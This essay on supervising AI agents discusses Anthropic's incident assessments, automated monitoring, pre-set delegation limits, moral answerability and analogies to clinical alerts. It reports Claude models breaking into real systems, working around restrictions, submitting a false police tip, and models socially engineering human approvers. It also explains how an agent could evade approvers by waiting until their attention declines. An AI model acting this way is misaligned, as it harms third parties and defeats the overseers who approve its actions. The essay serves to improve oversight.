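Some developers already supervise more agent activity than people could review case by case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In a partner's test, the models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To look for similar incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per record, one person would have needed about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

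Automated supervision can also block an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

The objection is that much of this supervision comes too late for the person harmed. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, missed a group of records that included the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic didn't find until August. The false murder tip also sat in the logs for more than two months. When one Claude model reviews another's work, their errors may be correlated, so the reviewer may miss the other's mistakes. Supervising the whole system can replace human checks on routine actions, but it is a poor substitute for them when an action can't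 be reversed.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues argue that oversight of agents has to begin before they act. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, they write, and reviewing patterns afterwards can be too late to prevent harm. They therefore want the person who delegates a task to write down the terms of the delegation, which they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

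- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which takes priority if they conflict;
- the actions, tools and data that are allowed or forbidden;
- the values and duties that should guide choices the rules don't settle;
- the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask a human.

For the web test, such an agenda could have allowed the model to fill in forms but not submit them, barred it from misleading strangers, and required it to stop at any page about a crime or an emergency. Baum and colleagues would enforce the agenda by training the agent to respond to it, building limits into the agent, and adding outside limits such as a sealed test environment. People then inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda.

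A manager who delegates to an employee does something similar, but can rely on the employee's training and ask whether they understand why a rule matters. Baum and colleagues point out that talking with an agent may not correct its future behavior. The reasons an employee would pick up from colleagues therefore have to be made explicit for the agent.

Nobody can write a complete agenda, especially for a system that may find strategies its overseer hasn't thought of. Baum and colleagues accept this and rely on repeated revision, but revision often comes after a failure has already harmed someone. Limits on access are more robust than lists of forbidden acts. An agent that can't reach the live internet can't submit a false tip through a police web form, even if nobody thought to forbid it. After the October incidents came to light, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal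 evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

The account also includes a view that Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability. On this view, the person who set an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This moral obligation requires less than liability does. The tester who wrote the web instructions would owe the police an explanation, but not necessarily money or an admission of carelessness.

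One objection to strict answerability is moral luck. Two testers could write identical instructions, and one agent might land on a recipe page while the other lands on a murder inquiry. Only the second tester would have something to answer for, although both took the same care. That seems acceptable if the tester only has to explain themselves, but punishment would be unfair. Strict answerability can supplement compensation from a deployer or developer but can't replace it, because people who are injured may still have medical bills to pay.

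Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, with different people responsible for each. The missing ban on form submissions looks like a failure of specification, so whoever wrote the instructions should answer for it. The 72 days before anyone found the tip look like a failure of inspection. If the instructions had banned form submissions and the model had submitted one anyway, the question would be how the developer had trained and contained it.

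### What carries over from medicine

Experience with clinical alerts shows that people can give careful attention to only a limited number of requests. Removing useless prompts should help programmers as much as it helps physicians. Claude Code's automatic mode removes some of these prompts by letting the agent read files and edit those within the project without asking for approval.

An explanation can increase clinicians' trust in a wrong recommendation, and an agent can produce a persuasive reason for almost any command. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the record given to its automated check, so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. A human approver could similarly read the command before the agent's reason for it, as a radiologist might read the scan before opening the AI result.

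The comparison holds only when errors are unintended. A bleed detector misses faint bleeds whoever is on duty, so its past results are a reasonable guide to the next scan. If an agent had aims of its own, it might behave well in tests and badly when it had more to gain. An error rate of 0.01% in testing would then provide little assurance, and the $25 value of a check would be based on the wrong error rate. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands on average but about 5% after the 50th prompt, so such an agent could also lower its chance of being caught by waiting until then.

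Evidence that current agents have goals of their own is weak. Anthropic lists four possible causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions hidden by an attacker, and a model pursuing its own goal. It reported not seeing the last of these in practice. According to Anthropic, the models in the four break-ins kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal their actions. However, when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

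Agents can undermine their overseers without having independent aims. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. A persistent agent can treat a human approver as another restriction to work around. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The broadcaster KRDO reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models in the institute's testing used social engineering to pressure a human approver. The institute had never seen a model deceive a real person so seriously without prompting.

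Unlike a radiologist using a bleed detector, a person who approves an AI agent's actions may have to consider whether the agent is trying to get them to approve. Such an approver needs information that doesn't pass through the agent, and a way to stop the agent that it can't disable. An approver whom the agent deliberately misled lacked the knowledge needed to decide well, and is less to blame than one who simply trusted a wrong answer. A developer is more to blame if it knew that its model might deceive approvers and let customers rely on their approval anyway.
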